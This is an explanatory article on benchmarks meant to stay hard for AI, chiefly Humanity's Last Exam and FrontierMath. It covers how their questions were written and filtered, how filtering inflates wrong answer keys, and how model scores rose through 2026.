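# Exams built to stay hard for AI, and how fast AI came to pass them

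## What these exams are and why they were written

Researchers compare AI models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. By 2024 the best models were scoring near the top of the best-known benchmarks, so several groups began writing much harder exams, which they hoped would stay too difficult for AI for years. Two of these became famous. *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE), published by Phan, Gatti and colleagues in 2025, has 2,500 questions written by experts in more than a hundred academic subjects. FrontierMath has several hundred unpublished mathematics problems. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, by the research institute Epoch AI, grades them from undergraduate to research level. Within about two years the leading models had solved nearly all of FrontierMath and could answer well over half of HLE.

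### How a model takes a test

HLE was in large part a reaction to MMLU, short for Massive Multitask Language Understanding. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) assembled MMLU's 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine. An easy question is how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100. A harder one is which blood vessel's damage would explain a man's blood results after thyroid surgery.

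To test a model, the researchers gave it up to five sample questions with their answers, then a new question followed by the word "Answer:". A language model assigns probabilities to whatever text might come next, so they took whichever of A, B, C and D had the highest probability as the model's choice. They checked these choices against the answer key and reported accuracy, the share of questions right. Random guessing yields 25%. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year, got 43.9%, and crowd workers with no special training got 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues put expert accuracy at 89.8%, which is partly an estimate. They used the 95th-percentile score of real candidates on exams such as the US medical licensing test, and made what they call an "educated guess" where they had no such score.

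The newer exams rely much less on multiple choice. HLE and FrontierMath both grade only the final answer. On HLE, a model writes out its reasoning and a final answer, and a second AI model judges whether that answer matches the answer key. On FrontierMath, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the model can run Python code while it works, submits its answer as a short program, and gets one point if the answer is right and none otherwise.

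A model may answer the same question differently on different tries, so its score depends on how many tries are counted. Pass@1 is the share of questions a model solves in a single attempt, and pass@N is the share it solves at least once in N attempts. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports two runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro on the 48 problems then in FrontierMath's hardest tier. Each run solved six problems, or 13%, but not the same six. Together they solved eight, for a pass@2 of 17%.

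### Why the older tests stopped being useful

MMLU replaced earlier tests that had become too easy for AI. Researchers introduced a language test called GLUE in 2018, and within a year the top models beat the human score on it. Models beat the human score on its harder successor, SuperGLUE, about as quickly. Hendrycks and colleagues thought MMLU's breadth made it likely to be "an enduring and informative goalpost", and it remained useful for about four years. By 2024 the leading models had passed 90%, slightly above the estimate for experts, leaving little room for better models to score higher.

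In September 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that Hendrycks directs, and the company Scale AI asked experts everywhere for harder questions. They wrote in the Center's appeal, *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam*, that OpenAI's newest model had just performed around the ceiling on all the most popular benchmarks, so nobody could track progress well any more. Hendrycks traced the idea for the exam to a conversation with Elon Musk, who had looked at the MMLU questions and called them "undergrad level" (Fortune, 2025).

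One harder test, GPQA, already existed. David Rein and colleagues made it at the end of 2023, and its name stands for graduate-level, "Google-proof" questions and answers. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarizes the test. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote 448 questions with four options each. Skilled people from outside the relevant field then tried them with unrestricted web access, spending more than half an hour per question on average. They got 34%, not far above guessing. People who held or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field got 65%, or 74% after discounting questions they judged flawed in retrospect. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, got 39%. Most published scores are for GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong.

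GPQA Diamond stayed hard for a fairly long time. According to Epoch AI, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o scores 49%, and Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, scores 87%. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking team, argues in Epoch's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* that the test was "only really saturated in winter of 2025", two years after its creation. It stayed hard even after the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and which abruptly saturated some supposedly hard mathematics tests. Burnham credits the effort and money that went into the test, above all into having so many experts try each other's questions.

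By September 2026, the top three scores in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* were 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%. The exam has 198 questions, so first and third place are about a question and a half apart. Vals AI, which tests models independently, has stopped running new models on the exam. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* reports a similar score of 96.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

This is saturation. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are too close to separate statistically and are approaching the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If the scores are that close but still far from the top, the paper calls it stagnation. If the five best models at HLE's launch had all scored around 3%, as GPT-4o (2.7%) and Grok 2 (3.0%) did, HLE would have started out stagnant. The difference matters because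 a stagnant benchmark can become informative again when a new kind of model scores well above the others.

This definition of saturation does not depend on human performance. In Vals AI's runs of GPQA Diamond, OpenAI's o1 scored 73% and its GPT-5 scored 86%. Both scores are above experts' 65% on the full GPQA, yet the test still clearly separated the two models. Saturation is also not always bad. Akhtar and colleagues point out that if a test was sound to begin with, many models scoring near the top means that AI has mastered the task.

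A worse reason for scores to rise is contamination, which occurs when test questions or answers get into a model's training data. MMLU is exposed to it because the students who compiled it took the questions from free online sources, including practice material for the Graduate Record Examination, and language models are trained on text from the web. A model may have been trained on a question and its answer together. The usual check is a held-out set, meaning questions whose answers a given developer cannot see. Of those 48 Tier 4 problems, for example, OpenAI had access to 28 with their solutions, and Epoch AI held back the other 20. The Center for AI Safety also keeps a small private set for HLE to catch models that have memorised the public answers. A held-out set can expose memorisation, but it does not keep an exam hard for more capable models.

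### What passing might mean

People soon wanted these exams not only to rank models but also to show how close we were to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people can do, though definitions vary. An AGI canary is a task whose solution is taken as an early sign that AGI is near, named after the birds that miners took underground to warn them of bad air. The term is unrelated to "canary string", a marker that test makers put in their files so that developers can keep those files out of training data.

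*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2024) uses "canaries" to mean early warning signs of transformative progress in AI. The method for choosing them, described in the earlier paper *Canaries in Technology Mines*, is fairly demanding. Experts name milestones and then map which ones depend on which, and only a milestone that underpins several others qualifies. Popular lists are looser. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni's 2020 list, which *Response to Oren Etzioni* reprints with objections, included fully self-driving cars and AI doctors.

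Nobody appears to have picked HLE by drawing such a map, but journalists still treated it as a canary. In January 2025, The New York Times ran a column headlined *When AI passes this test, look out*. A year later, the headline of Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) suggested that a high score might point to the first signs of AGI. Phan and colleagues had already written that high accuracy "would not alone suggest" AGI or the ability to do research unaided. The organisers' own publicity was less careful. Reuters' *AI experts ready 'Humanity's Last Exam' to stump powerful tech* (2024) describes a project that would determine when expert-level AI has arrived, which is close to what the headlines implied.

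Much of the confusion about these exams comes from treating three questions as one: whether the test will stay hard, whether it measures what its makers say it measures, and whether passing it would mean that AGI is near. Answering yes to one of these questions doesn't settle the other two.

Test makers have tended to be hopeful that their tests would stay hard. The first version of the HLE paper called it the "final" closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind, meaning one in which every question has a definite answer that a grader can check. The journal version, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, drops the word "final". Burnham went further in Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), where he declares a whole type of benchmark obsolete: text-only tasks with easily graded answers that a human expert could finish in several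 hours. Most of HLE fits that description. FrontierMath also fits it closely, although its hardest problems take a specialist days.

A test can stay hard for years without measuring what people think it measures. Practitioners commonly treat the single MMLU score as a measure of general capability. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) checks this with item response analysis, a method from educational testing that uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to work out how each question separates strong candidates from weak ones. MMLU's questions fall by design into two parts, and the paper finds that these do not measure one interchangeable ability. It also cites an earlier finding that letting models reason in writing before they answer does not raise their MMLU scores and sometimes lowers them, as one would expect if the test mostly measures recall. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence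 of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) raises a similar doubt about FrontierMath and other mathematics sets. When only the final answer counts, a model might reach it by pattern-matching or a lucky shortcut, although FrontierMath's makers tried to write problems whose answers are hard to guess. This is a reason to be cautious about what the scores mean, but it does not show that the models failed to reason.

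As for AGI, Manuel Schottdorf, a neuroscientist who contributed a question to HLE, told Live Science that a good score on it is "a necessary, but not a sufficient criterion" for true intelligence. On that view, a low score is much more informative than a high one. Whether a good score is even necessary is debatable. One HLE question is about how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports, and it is hard to see why an AI would need to know this to do most human work. An earlier test has also proved a misleading sign of AGI. Burnham recalls a five-item checklist for AGI that included a good score on Winograd schemas, which are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that a reader can resolve only with some knowledge of the world. Models have since all but saturated that test without reaching AGI, though Burnham still thinks the result marked a real advance in computers' ability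 to handle ordinary language.

GPQA shows how much the three answers can differ for a single test. It stayed hard for two years. Burnham is confident that models which do well on it can also answer similar self-contained science questions, so in that narrow sense it measured what its makers intended. But his colleague Tom Adamczewski, who develops benchmarks at Epoch, says that if someone had told him in 2020 that AI would answer such questions, he would have predicted much bigger effects on the economy and society than he saw when models scored about 50%. He attributes some of that gap to his own naivety, and suspects the rest comes from the difficulty of turning long, complicated real-world work into something a benchmark can score.

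## How the questions were written and filtered

HLE and FrontierMath used different methods to keep their questions hard. HLE invited questions from experts everywhere and rejected those that leading models of 2024 could already answer. For FrontierMath, Epoch AI had a much smaller group of mathematicians write problems that would take a specialist hours or days. HLE's method works for almost any subject, but a question with a wrong answer key passes its filter more easily than a sound one.

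### Humanity's Last Exam

Experts had until 1 November 2024 to submit questions. Scale AI offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper, and those with more accepted questions would be listed earlier. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI wanted writers with at least five years in a technical job or training at PhD level, because the models had done too well on questions written by undergraduates. They advised that a question was probably unsuitable if a randomly chosen undergraduate could understand it.

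Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries contributed questions, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. Each question had to come with an answer, a detailed solution, and the contributor's name and affiliation. Mathematics makes up 41% of the finished exam, biology and medicine 11%, and the humanities and social sciences 9%. Some fields are unexpected, such as chess and classical ballet. One classics question requires translating the part of a Roman tombstone inscription written in Palmyrene, an ancient Syrian script.

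Before any reviewer saw a question, the organisers' system tested it on several leading models. Phan and colleagues list GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus o1-mini and o1-preview for questions without an image. GPT-4o then compared the models' answers with the writer's answer key. A question with an exact answer could advance only if every model got it wrong. On multiple-choice questions, the organisers allowed one model to be right, since it might have guessed. They logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

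When a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged the writer to change the question, for example by adding answer options, to make lucky answers less likely. This was sensible, but it also let writers keep adjusting a question until the models failed.

People then reviewed the questions in two rounds. In the first, one to three reviewers with graduate degrees scored each question from 0 to 5 and suggested improvements, which cut the 13,000 questions to about 6,000 candidates. In the second, the organisers and the most thorough first-round reviewers chose the final set. They wanted questions with one objectively correct answer. They rejected requests for proofs or explanations, which an automatic grader could not mark, and questions about what is ethical. They also marked down questions that were hard only because of heavy calculation, since the models in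 the filter had no calculator.

The reviewers did not have to confirm that the answers were right. The instructions give an estimate of three to five minutes per question. A reviewer who lacked the background, or who would need more than five minutes to solve the problem, only had to judge whether the question fitted the guidelines. Reviewers could mark a question as "unsure" if the answer did not convince them. After the release, the organisers ran a programme for reporting errors and recruited students from leading American universities to solve a sample of the questions in full.

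Reviewers could accept a question below graduate level if the half-dozen models used for testing had failed it, so "hard" partly meant hard for those particular models. The instructions also permit a few riddles and film and television trivia questions.

About 24% of the questions in the public exam are multiple-choice, with at least five options each, so random guessing succeeds at most a fifth of the time. The rest require an exact answer, such as a number or a short phrase. Around 14% of the questions require interpreting an image.

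So many people sent in questions after the release that the organisers assembled a second private set from them, in addition to the one they had held back from the start. They also had someone check by hand each question that a model got right with web search but wrong without it, and removed the question if its answer was easy to look up. Scores were about the same after these removals.

### FrontierMath

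*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) announced Epoch AI's exam in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed, including professors, Fields medallists and people who write questions for the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main contest for school students. Other mathematicians then reviewed each problem for correctness and ambiguity and checked its difficulty rating. The announcement mentions no rule that models had to fail a problem before it could be included.

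FrontierMath has four tiers of difficulty. Epoch AI describes Tiers 1-3 as ranging from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones suitable for an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. Tiers 1-3 originally had 300 problems and Tier 4 had 50, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. After a large correction in June 2026, 295 and 43 remain. Epoch AI has published twelve of the remaining problems as samples and reports scores on the others.

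One of Epoch AI's two main protections is that the problems are new and unpublished, so they should not be in a model's training data. This also makes it reasonable to let models search the web during the test, as Epoch AI has done, because they can look up mathematical papers, as a mathematician would, but will not find the problems themselves. However, OpenAI, which funded the exam, has access to much of it.

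The second protection is that the answers are very hard to guess. Most are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects, and Besiroglu and colleagues wanted there to be less than a 1% chance of guessing one without doing the mathematics. Reviewers also looked for shortcuts that might lead to the answer without real understanding.

A computer can easily mark these answers. The model submits a short Python function, named answer(), that takes no input and returns the answer. This lets the model give a matrix or a number with hundreds of digits without writing it out. A script runs the function, which has 30 seconds to finish, and checks the result against the stored solution, either by exact matching or by confirming that two expressions are equivalent. According to Epoch AI, the model can use up to a million tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write, to think and run Python.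 At 660,000 tokens it must submit something.

*Supplementary Data 2 Sample Problems in FrontierMath* reprints ten public problems, including "Testing Artin's primitive root conjecture". This problem concerns the remainders left when the powers a, a², a³ and so on are divided by a prime number p, where a is a whole number that is not a multiple of p. Some power always leaves a remainder of 1, and the exponent of the first power that does is called the order of a.

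For p = 7, the powers of 2 leave remainders 2, 4 and 1, so the order of 2 is 3. The powers of 3 leave 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so the order of 3 is 6. For p = 11, the order of 2 is 10 and the order of 3 is 5. Roughly, the problem asks for the proportion of all primes for which 2 has the larger order, though the exact statement uses a limit of approximate orders. The solver multiplies this proportion by a million and gives the whole-number part.

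A program could easily estimate the proportion by comparing the two orders for the first million primes, but the estimate would probably be accurate to only about three decimal places. The marking script requires six, so that solvers can't pass by running an experiment without some theory of how the orders are distributed.

This problem also shows how little outside checking the samples received. Its statement contained a nonsensical formula for about four months, and apparently nobody reported it until the forum post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, whose writer noticed it within five minutes. The mathematician who wrote the problem agreed that the formula was nonsense, and Epoch AI fixed it. But the mathematician thought it too strong to call the whole problem nonsense, because models had reportedly tried approaches that gave approximately correct answers, so they seemed to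 have understood the problem.

Some contributors took the rule against guessing more seriously than others. The mathematician behind the Artin problem treated it as a critical constraint, while another contributor, Daniel Litt, has written that he did not fully take it in. Requiring a numerical answer also limits what a problem can test. The forum post's writer had helped choose problems for contests that require numerical answers, and found it surprisingly hard to make them as creative as problems that require a proof. FrontierMath's makers tried hard to get around this, but the writer suspects that many of their problems still come down to familiar methods and careful calculation.

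### The effect of keeping only what models fail

HLE's filter guaranteed that the first scores would be low. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1 had already failed almost every question that reached the exam, so their scores of 2.7% to 8.0% mostly reflected how the organisers had picked the questions. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores are "partially by design" and attribute the few correct answers to chance, since a model can correctly answer a question it failed before. They warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

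FrontierMath's first scores are more informative about the models. Epoch AI tested six models, and none solved more than 2% of the problems. If mathematicians chose those problems without regard to what the models could do, as the announcement suggests, the low scores reflect the models' ability rather than how the problems were selected.

A model's failure on a question during filtering is also weak evidence of how long the question will stay too hard for AI. Suppose that six models each have a 30% chance of answering a certain question correctly on any one try. If their failures are independent, all six will fail it about 12% of the time (0.7^6). The question then enters the exam as one that no model could answer, alongside questions that models really won't be able to answer for years. A slightly better model may suddenly answer many of the questions that earlier models already had some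 chance of getting right.

A more serious problem is that the filter raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which (5%) have wrong keys, and the models can solve 80% of the other 950. The filter removes those 760 solved questions and keeps 190. When a model answers a faulty question correctly, its answer doesn't match the key, so the filter counts it as a failure. All 50 faulty questions therefore stay in, unless a model happens to make the same mistake as the writer. The exam then has 240 questions, about 21% of them with wrong keys, so a model that answered every question correctly would score only about 79%.

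The problem gets worse as the models used for filtering get better, because they remove more of the sound questions and leave the faulty ones. With the same 1,000 candidates, the results are:

| Share of sound questions the models solve | Sound questions kept | Faulty questions kept | Faulty share of the exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% |
| 80% | 190 | 50 | 21% |
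| 90% | 95 | 50 | 34% |
| 98% | 19 | 50 | 72% |

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) gives a general formula for the share of questions with wrong answer keys after filtering. That share equals the share before filtering, times the fraction of wrongly keyed questions that survive, divided by the fraction of all questions that survive. In the main example, 5% of questions have wrong keys before filtering, all of those survive, and 24% of all questions survive, so the share after filtering is 0.05 × 1 ÷ 0.24, or 21%.

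For HLE, about 13,000 of 70,000 attempts passed the filter, or 19%. If every faulty question survived, wrong answer keys would be a little over five times as common among the questions that passed as among all submissions. This estimate is probably too high, since some of the 70,000 attempts were presumably new versions of the same question. The prizes may have made matters worse, because a contributor who had made an honest mistake saw the models fail, just as they would have on an excellent question.

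Guo measured the effect on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to test image-recognition models. People have relabelled its 50,000 validation images twice, so researchers can apply a filter and count how many wrong labels get through. By the main relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. The share rises to 28% among the images that a single standard model gets wrong, and to 61% among the 1,892 images that all 66 models in the main group get wrong. Only 11% of those 1,892 images are correctly labelled pictures of a single object, the kind a test maker hopes to find. The rest mostly have wrong labels or show several objects.

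These percentages come from photographs, not expert questions, so they do not carry over to HLE. But the mechanism only requires that a model lose the point when the answer key is wrong, which is also true of a written exam. Guo cites HLE as a benchmark built from questions that current models must fail.

Human review after the filter can repair some of the damage, but the results are mixed. For ImageNet-A, people picked out the clear pictures from photographs that a particular kind of model had misclassified. Guo finds that about 10% of its labels are wrong, no more than in ImageNet as a whole. Review of ImageNet-Hard removed 2,280 images with debatable labels, yet 32% of its images from ImageNet still have no correct label.

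HLE's reviewers had a harder job than either group. Anyone can easily tell whether a photograph shows a dog, but one HLE question asks for the closed syllables in a verse of the Psalms according to the latest research on medieval Hebrew pronunciation. Few people could check that in five minutes. Even if reviewers had removed half the faulty questions in the worked example and no sound ones, 25 of the remaining 215, or about 12%, would still have wrong answer keys.

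Before HLE, *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) pointed out another drawback of this kind of filtering. It can remove all coverage of skills that a task needs but the filtering model already has. The resulting test may look broad but cover only the models' weaknesses.

Filtering can also distort comparisons between models. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reports that rankings changed most when the strongest models did the filtering. On HLE's text-only questions, o1 scored 7.8% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 8.5%, but this small gap does not show which was better, because only o1 had helped filter the questions. The models used for filtering were not always at a large disadvantage, though. Grok 2 was not used either, and it scored only 3.2%.

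### What the makers said a score would show

Phan and colleagues, who made HLE, wrote that a model with a high score would have shown that it knows the latest science and can answer questions with definite, checkable answers at an expert level. But they added that the exam does not test open-ended research or creative problem-solving. They said it "may be the last academic exam we need to give to models" but is "far from the last benchmark for AI". *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the journal version, instead presents the exam as a way to hasten the move to more dynamic and open-ended tests. According to the original call for questions, future AI would eventually surpass every static benchmark.

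"Expert-level" is a little misleading because no human expert could answer more than a small part of an exam that covers Hebrew phonology, organic chemistry and hummingbird anatomy. A model could know far more than any one person and still score below 50%. It could also score well overall while being weaker in every field than that field's specialists.

Besiroglu and colleagues made a bolder claim for FrontierMath. They said each problem tests "genuine mathematical understanding", and they called the benchmark a significant step toward evaluating whether AI has research-level mathematical reasoning. They took the first scores as evidence of a large gap between AI and the "collective prowess" of mathematicians. Two Fields medallists who saw some of the research-level problems agreed that these were very hard. Timothy Gowers had no idea how to solve the ones he saw. Terence Tao thought that,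 without a real expert in the area, basically the only way to solve them in the near term would be for a semi-expert, such as a graduate student in a related field, to work with AI and algebra software.

The announcement does not explain what a score in the middle of the range would mean. The writer of the forum post, a former Olympiad silver medallist and so close to the ideal reader of such results, would not have known what to conclude from a score of 60%. The mathematician behind the Artin problem felt the same, because the problems differ so much in how easy they are to guess and in whether they need depth or breadth. Secrecy makes scores even harder to interpret, since outsiders cannot examine the problems a model has solved. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, replied that he was no longer sure the privacy was worth the trouble. He suggested that future projects could collect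 about 30 new problems in a month, test all the models on them immediately, and then publish them.

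## How fast the scores rose

In July 2025 the best model solved 6% of FrontierMath's hardest tier. In September 2026 the best solved 98% or more. HLE scores rose more slowly, and in autumn 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 got 74% with web search and other tools. Yet as late as November 2025 the two exams had looked about equally far from being solved, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 38% on both HLE and FrontierMath's Tiers 1-3.

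### Humanity's Last Exam

The early scores come from a leaderboard that Phan and colleagues kept with Scale AI. Each model answered all the public questions and stated how confident it was in each answer. The organisers finalised the set of 2,500 questions in April 2025. By 7 August 2025 the leaderboard had 33 entries, scoring from 2.7% to 25.3%, with twelve above 10%. The top score had a margin of error of plus or minus 1.7 points, so the rise was far too large to be due to chance.

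The models' confidence also became a little more realistic. The organisers measure this with a calibration error, which is roughly the typical gap between how sure a model claims to be and how often it is right. A model that claims 90% confidence and is right 10% of the time has a gap of 80 points. At launch, the errors were mostly above 80. In August 2025, the top-scoring model had an error of 50. The lowest error on the leaderboard was 34, from a model that got 20.3% of the questions right and was still badly overconfident.

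In 2026 many of the published scores came from the models' developers. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in March and tested it on Humanity's Last Exam. It scored 56.8% by reasoning alone and 64.7% with web search and code. To keep the model from looking up the answers, Anthropic blocked known sites that discuss the exam and marked an answer wrong if the model had taken it from such a source.

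Independent scores were lower. Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos, 53%, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. By autumn the highest score in Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark* was 61.4%, for Claude Opus 5.5. The 74.2% for Fable 5.2 comes from Anthropic's own page, *Claude Fable 5.2*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 57.2% for Astra, also with tools. All the scores below are on the final version of the exam.

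| Date | Model | Score | Tools | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, early 2025 | GPT-4o | 2.7% | None | HLE's organisers |
| Launch, early 2025 | o1 | 8.0% | None | HLE's organisers |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 25.3% | None | HLE's organisers |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 38.3% | None | HLE's organisers |
| March 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | None | Anthropic |
| March 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 64.7% | Web search, code | Anthropic |
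| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 53% | Not stated | Artificial Analysis |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 57.2% | Yes | OpenAI |
| Autumn 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.4% | Not stated | Artificial Analysis |
| Autumn 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.2% | Yes | Anthropic |

Anthropic's scores on HLE barely changed for about five months in 2026, then rose. Between March and the start of September, the company released four strong models: Mythos Preview, Fable 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. With tools, all four scored between 63% and 66%. This could have meant that HLE had reached its practical limit because most of the remaining questions had wrong answer keys. But Opus 5.5 then reached 67.7% and Fable 5.2 scored more than six points higher, so any limit is above 65%.

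Models from other developers scored not far below the closely grouped ones. LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*, a page that collects published scores, lists an August version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 60.0% with tools and 42.7% without. DeepSeek, the model's Chinese developer, reported both figures.

### FrontierMath

Epoch AI ran most of the FrontierMath tests itself, which makes this record more consistent than HLE's. But the test conditions changed in November 2025, when Epoch AI let models use ten times as much text because they were increasingly hitting the limit. It also reran some of the best models.

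The first big gain on Tiers 1-3 came from reasoning models. The best score rose from under 2% in November 2024 to around 20% by April 2025, with OpenAI's o4-mini, according to Live Science's *AI outsmarted 30 of the world's top mathematicians at secret meeting*. Crouse, in *OpenAI’s o3*, gives a range of 15% to 19% for the same model in Epoch AI's tests. In December 2024, OpenAI had announced about 25% for an early version of o3, but Epoch AI was not involved in that test and got a lower score when it tested o3 itself. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used better software, more computation or a different selection of problems.

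By October 2025, the best single run on FrontierMath had reached 29%, according to Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025). OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 for science and math* later reported 40.3% on Tiers 1-3 for GPT-5.2 Thinking. GPT-5.4 Pro then scored 50% in a test that Epoch AI ran before the model's release and described in *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported 52.4% on Tiers 1-3 for GPT-5.5 Pro.

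Scores on FrontierMath's Tier 4 started lower. In July 2025 the top model, o4-mini, solved three of the 48 problems (6.3%), while Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and GPT-4.1 solved none (Wolf, 2025, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*). The largest jump of the following winter came from GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 31%. Epoch AI's staff entered the problems by hand on the ChatGPT website because their software kept timing out on this model (Epoch AI, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*).

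On 12 June 2026 Epoch AI replaced the original exam (v1) with a corrected one (v2), after finding errors in 42% of the problems. All scores rose, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5 first on both parts. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

| Date | Model | Tiers 1-3 | Tier 4 | Version | Tools | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Best of six models | under 2% | | v1 | Python | Epoch AI |
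| April 2025 | o4-mini | 15-19% | | v1 | Python | Epoch AI |
| July 2025 | o4-mini | | 6.3% | v1 | Python | Epoch AI |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 | 29% | | v1 | Python | Epoch AI |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | | 13% | v1 | Python; web search in one of two runs | Epoch AI |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 19% | v1 | Python | Epoch AI |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 40.3% | | v1 | Python | OpenAI |
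| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | | 31% | v1 | Those of the ChatGPT website | Epoch AI |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 50% | 38% | v1 | Not stated | Epoch AI |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 52.4% | 39.6% | v1 | Not stated | OpenAI |
| **12 June 2026** | **Series breaks: v2 replaces v1** | | | | | |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 87% | 88% | v2 | Python | Epoch AI |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | | 97.6% | v2 | Python | Epoch AI |
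| September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol | | 100% (reported) | v2 | Python | Epoch AI |

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the same day the programmer Simon Willison posted about it (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6 Astra*). Astra's 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4 means it missed one of the 41 private problems. GPT-6.1 Sol's perfect score is less certain. LLM Reference attributes it to a run that began on 29 September and is listed in Epoch AI's data file. The best score on Tiers 1-3 is reportedly about 94%.

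Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol are therefore one problem apart, and Tier 4 no longer distinguishes between models at their level. It still separates weaker models, such as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, at 78% on the same list, and xAI's Grok 4.7, at 17%.

At least ten points of the 48-point jump on Tier 4 in June came from a better model, unless Fable 5 had an unusually lucky run. Epoch AI removed seven of the 48 private problems and corrected at most twelve of the remaining 41, of which Fable 5 solved 36. Even if it would have failed all seven removed problems and twelve corrected ones in their original form, it would still have solved 24 of the original 48 (50%), compared with 19 (40%) for GPT-5.5 Pro in April. The rest of the jump could be due to the model, the corrections or both.

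The same calculation is of little use for Tiers 1-3, where Epoch AI corrected 123 problems. It puts Fable 5's minimum score on the old version at about 43%, which is below the score GPT-5.5 Pro actually got.

Older models gained much less from the corrections, because correcting a problem only helps a model that can solve it. After Epoch AI fixed a grading error in January 2026, GPT-5 Pro had seven correct answers out of 48 on Tier 4. On v2 it got eight out of 41.

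On the corrected exam, Tier 4 also stopped being harder for AI than Tiers 1-3. On v1, Gemini 3 Pro scored half as high on Tier 4 as on Tiers 1-3. On v2, Fable 5 scored equally well on both, although Tier 4 problems can take a specialist weeks.

### More reliable, or able to solve new problems?

A score can rise because a model solves more reliably what earlier models solved only now and then, or because it solves problems that no model had solved before. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI tried to separate the two in October 2025 by running GPT-5 on the 290 private problems of Tiers 1-3 over and over. His results show how pass@N grew with more attempts:

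| Attempts | Solved at least once | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 points |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 |

Each doubling of GPT-5's attempts added about one point less to its score than the doubling before. Some earlier evidence had suggested that each doubling adds about the same amount, which would mean that a model would eventually solve everything with enough attempts. From the shrinking gains, Burnham estimated that GPT-5 would stay below 50% no matter how many attempts it had. As a check, he gave it another hundred attempts at each of ten problems that no model had solved, and it solved none of them.

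Epoch AI then pooled all its runs of every model and found that 165 of the 290 problems (57%) had been solved at least once. Most of these were solved in more than one group of runs, so models from different companies mostly solved the same problems. The main exception was OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which solved 14 problems that no other model did and was the only model in the pool with a web search tool.

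Five months later, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 50% of the Tiers 1-3 problems in a single run. Burnham had thought GPT-5 could never solve more than that, even with unlimited attempts, so luck alone doesn't explain the improvement. But earlier models had already solved 57% between them, so the score by itself doesn't show that GPT-5.4 Pro solved any problem for the first time.

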